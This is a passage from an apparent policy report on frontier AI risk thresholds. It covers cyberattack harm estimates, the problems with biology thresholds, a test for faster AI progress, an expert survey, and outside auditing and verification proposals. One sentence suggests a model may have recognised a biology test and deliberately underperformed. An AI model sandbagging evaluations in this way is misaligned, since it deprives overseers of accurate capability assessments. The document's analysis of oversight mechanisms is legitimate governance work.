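Keeping the tasks secret also addresses much of the worry that precise thresholds would help attackers. An attacker learns little from the number of exercises, the pass mark and the score. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* similarly recommends that the government keep some technical detail of its own classified tests of frontier models secret, but publish the categories of capability, the standard of evidence and the process for deciding. A developer could then predict before training ends whether the government would review its model. Biology needs more care, because the test questions and answers can themselves be dangerous.

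### A common threshold for cyberattacks

A developer that adopted a strict clause alone would be at a disadvantage to its rivals. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose minimum thresholds for the whole industry in their July 2026 paper. Each company could set stricter thresholds, but all would use the same measurements.

For misuse, the paper uses the expected-harm formula (attempts × chance of success × harm per success, minus the same figure without AI). Anterola and colleagues divide an estimated $500 billion a year in cybercrime among ten kinds of attack, then estimate what a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it through a public service. Four of the ten are below.

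| Kind of attack | Attempts without AI | Extra attempts with AI | Success rate of extra attempts | Harm per success | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account theft | 80 million | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Fraud by business email | 2 million | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against large firms | 50,000 | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
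| Unknown flaws in hardened organisations | 2,500 | 125 | 1% | $50 million | $0.06 billion |

All ten together come to $67.9 billion a year. The 60 per cent in the ransomware row comes from TLO, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which Mythos Preview completed in six of ten attempts. The authors chose most of the other inputs themselves, as illustrations.

They then adjust the total for how the developer releases the model.

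| Release condition | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model | $135.8 billion |
| Public service | $67.9 billion |
| Public service with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Service for vetted users only | $0.32 billion |
| Use inside the company only | Less than $0.01 billion |

The paper compares these totals with $1 billion, the property damage figure in California's definition of catastrophic risk. To keep the damage below that, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 per cent of what a public service allows. This turns a vague promise of "trusted access" into something an auditor could test, for instance by measuring how often a criminal gets through the identity checks. The comparison is loose, though, because California's figure is for one incident, while most of the $67.9 billion comes from a huge number of small crimes.

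The dollar total is also a poor measure of hacking skill. By the paper's figures, a model that completed two of ten TLO attempts would add $55.9 billion in harm, and one that completed none would add $49.9 billion, because most of the harm comes from phishing and similar crimes. Almost any capable model released to the public would therefore exceed a $1 billion limit. The estimate also leaves out AI's help to defenders. If that help cancelled three-quarters of the harm from low-skill crime, $30.7 billion would remain.

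The proposed minimum would require stronger safeguards once a model's rate of completing the whole TLO attack was distinguishable from zero, and does not depend on the dollar figure. Everyone would use the same software and a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. The budget has to be fixed because raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved models' results by as much as 59 per cent. Under this rule, both GPT-5.5, which completed two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview would have triggered safeguards in April 2026. OpenAI did classify GPT-5.5 as High, and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview although no cyber threshold required it to.

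The rule has a statistical flaw. To avoid relying on one lucky attempt, the authors require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the method they chose, the Clopper–Pearson interval, a single success always meets this requirement, so it doesn't guard against luck. One completion in ten, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.3 per cent. Requiring a lower end above 5 per cent would fix this, since it would take three completions in ten, and GPT-5.5 would have fallen short.

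Fixed numbers also go out of date quickly. The lowest level already distinguishes between few of the leading models, since both Astra models have broken into the much harder Zero Energy network. To allow for this, the paper proposes higher levels, for finding new flaws and for breaking into hardened targets, but sets no pass marks for them. A fixed threshold therefore needs a date for its next review. The FRONTIER Act would have officials review the minimum requirements for frameworks at least once a year.

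Publishing a common minimum would not make rivals adopt it, and California's law does not penalise a developer for missing a shared standard, according to the paper. A developer could still commit to the shared measurement first. Customers and regulators could then at least see which of its rivals had not.

### Why biology has no number

The harm formula needs three inputs, and for biological attacks the paper finds that nobody can observe any of them. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that the yearly number is effectively zero, nobody has measured how often a complete attempt succeeds, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three, but they have no record of past attacks to correct their estimates against, whereas data on cybercrime eventually make it possible to spot a bad estimate.

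AI's effect also depends on which stage of an attack it helps with. The paper treats an attack as a chain of stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and the attacker has to complete every one. Suppose a novice has a 50 per cent chance of planning an attack properly and a 1 per cent chance of managing all the later stages, or 0.5 per cent overall. A model that made the planning perfect would double the overall chance to 1 per cent, while one that raised the chance of managing the later stages to 10 per cent would increase it tenfold, to 5 per cent. Current tests mostly measure knowledge and planning, where models already score near the maximum, but the hardest barriers are physical or depend on laboratory skill.

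Those barriers may protect less than the chain suggests. If a stage has two independent ways through, each with a 10 per cent chance of working, an attacker who can try both has a 19 per cent chance of getting through. Laboratory automation is also weakening some of the physical barriers.

To set a threshold, the authors want a test that is still hard enough for current models, that several organisations have validated, and that covers the whole chain. They found none. Anthropic's trials with human experts come closest, but other companies do not run them and outsiders cannot repeat them. The results also show no steady trend. The experts' gain rose from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, but Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than its predecessor. The drop could be chance, or the model may have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed.

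The paper therefore describes a possible future threshold. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a computer simulation would combine their estimates. The threshold would apply if the model's help at the hardest stages raised the chance of success by more than a set ratio, such as two, "at the 90th percentile" of the simulations. The natural reading is that one simulation in ten above the ratio would be enough, but another reader might think that nine in ten had to be above it. Even a paper devoted to precise thresholds can leave room for dispute, which a worked example in the clause would remove.

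### A test for faster AI progress

For automated AI research, the paper measures the pace of progress rather than harm. OpenAI's Critical threshold mentions progress at five times the 2024 pace "for several months", and Anthropic's mentions a doubling of the pace. The paper shows that these can be equivalent. Three months at five times the normal pace yield 15 months of progress, and a year at double the pace yields two years of progress, so each adds a year more progress than usual. The paper proposes a common threshold of at least five times the normal pace for at least three months, which it describes as also compatible with Google DeepMind's unquantified wording.

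The test has three steps:

1. Measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score.
2. Calculate the company's normal pace from a fixed past period. If the period moved forward, a steady acceleration would keep raising the standard.
3. Divide the improvement between two of the company's leading models by the time between their releases, and compare the result with the normal pace.

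For Mythos Preview, the authors took approximate scores from Anthropic's system card. The model scored 161, and Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145, so the gain was equivalent to 43.6 points a year. Anthropic's normal pace had been 16.4 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Mythos Preview's pace was 2.66 times that, well below five times.

Anyone with the scores and dates can repeat this test, whereas outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's finding on Astra. But the test misses sustained acceleration. A company that progressed at four times its normal pace for years would never reach the threshold of five, although it would gain Anthropic's extra year of progress every four months. A developer could also avoid the threshold by delaying a release. If a new model scored 21 points more than the previous one and came out after 92 days, the ratio would be 5.1. Releasing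 it after 100 days would lower the ratio to 4.7. The authors would prefer to use the date a model became available inside the company, but outsiders would need an audit to learn it.

The index also cannot show whether progress sped up because of automated research or something else, such as more computing power. The authors argue that unusually fast progress deserves extra precautions whatever the cause, since defenders would have less time to adapt.

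### What 166 experts wanted

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) report that experts care more about whether outsiders can check a threshold than about whether it is a number. The researchers, from Oxford University, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD, surveyed 166 people in autumn 2024 and asked them to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

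| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| External actors should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how people set thresholds | 1.54 |
| Accredited third parties should verify whether a system exceeds a threshold | 1.28 |
| Thresholds can be subject to Goodhart's law | 1.20 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Companies should assess their own systems | 0.79 |
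| Thresholds should be at least partly numerical | 0.62 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Almost a third of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical. They could still want verification, because a clause that names the user, the baseline and the versions it covers is easier to check, even without a number.

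Respondents from companies were less supportive of outside scrutiny. When asked whether a developer should notify an independent public body after exceeding a capability threshold, they gave an average score of 0.5, compared with 1.33 for everyone else.

The survey is limited evidence. Most invitees belonged to the OECD's network of AI policy experts, and fewer than half of all invitees took part. Schuett and colleagues also did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea. The answers predate OpenAI's current framework and the disputes over it, which may have changed some minds.

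In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) likewise argued that independent bodies should help set thresholds as well as test models against them. They pointed to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had passed Google's early warning level for cyberattacks. Google alone had decided where to set the threshold, whether the model had crossed it, and what to do about it.

### Letting outsiders make the finding

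An outside auditor could make the threshold finding, or at least confirm it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan, in which auditors could test versions of a model without its safeguards, read internal risk assessments, meeting notes and decision logs, and interview staff. For a threshold finding, these records matter as much as the model, because they would show whether testers and managers disagreed. To protect secrets, auditors could work on the company's premises or on monitored computers. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate or audit AI, so they have a stake in the idea but are also unusually well placed to know what access an auditor needs.

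Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. Auditors at the lowest level, AAL-1, rely heavily on what the company tells them, and an audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000. AAL-2 involves deeper access and checks on the whole organisation, for about $1 million or more. The two highest levels would detect deliberate deception by the company and could cost several million dollars a year, but nobody can yet carry them out. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. Even the highest prices are small compared with the cost of delaying a leading model.

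**Who pays** is harder to settle. Evaluators currently rely on philanthropy and payments from AI companies. An auditor who depends on a developer for future work has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee does not depend on the result. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares industry-funded evaluators to the credit-rating agencies that, before the 2008 financial crisis, took fees from the companies selling the securities they rated. Brundage and his co-authors list alternatives, including payment by insurers, an industry levy and a regulator-run fund, but do not choose between them because there is little evidence on which works best. A fund that also assigned the auditors would remove the most obvious conflict, since developers could not pick lenient ones.

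Disagreements need a procedure too. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, the company may correct factual errors and respond to the draft conclusions, and the auditor records the company's objections. Unresolved disputes go to arbitration. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, much as financial auditors do when they cannot obtain evidence. For a threshold, that could mean treating the model as having reached it.

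The plan does not specify which finding applies during the arbitration. Applying the stricter one would be consistent with the rule for uncertain results, and a short deadline would prevent a mistaken auditor from delaying a harmless model for long. An arbitrator would also need a published standard, which the expert panel in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft apparently lacked.

The FRONTIER Act would give some outside judgments legal force. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain a federally licensed verifier. This requirement would cover roughly five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says verifiers could see unredacted records at any time. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports by invitation and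 had no such right.

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then restrict the model for up to 45 days under a provisional order, or for 90 days at a time under a final one. The developer could demand a hearing where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then appeal to the federal courts.

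However, the verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions were good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, not whether the model had reached a capability threshold. That standard is at least as open to interpretation as "reasonably hardened", and a developer could defend almost any release by predicting large enough benefits. The bill leaves officials to write the minimum requirements for frameworks, which could include a baseline, a success rate and a rule for uncertain results.

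OpenAI's proposal for federal rules has a similar gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the company described the preemption of state law in far more detail than threshold definitions, measurement methods or the institutions that would do the assessing. Auditors cannot make up for this alone. Brundage and his co-authors report that outsiders have verified few safety claims so far, partly because companies rarely make claims specific enough to verify.
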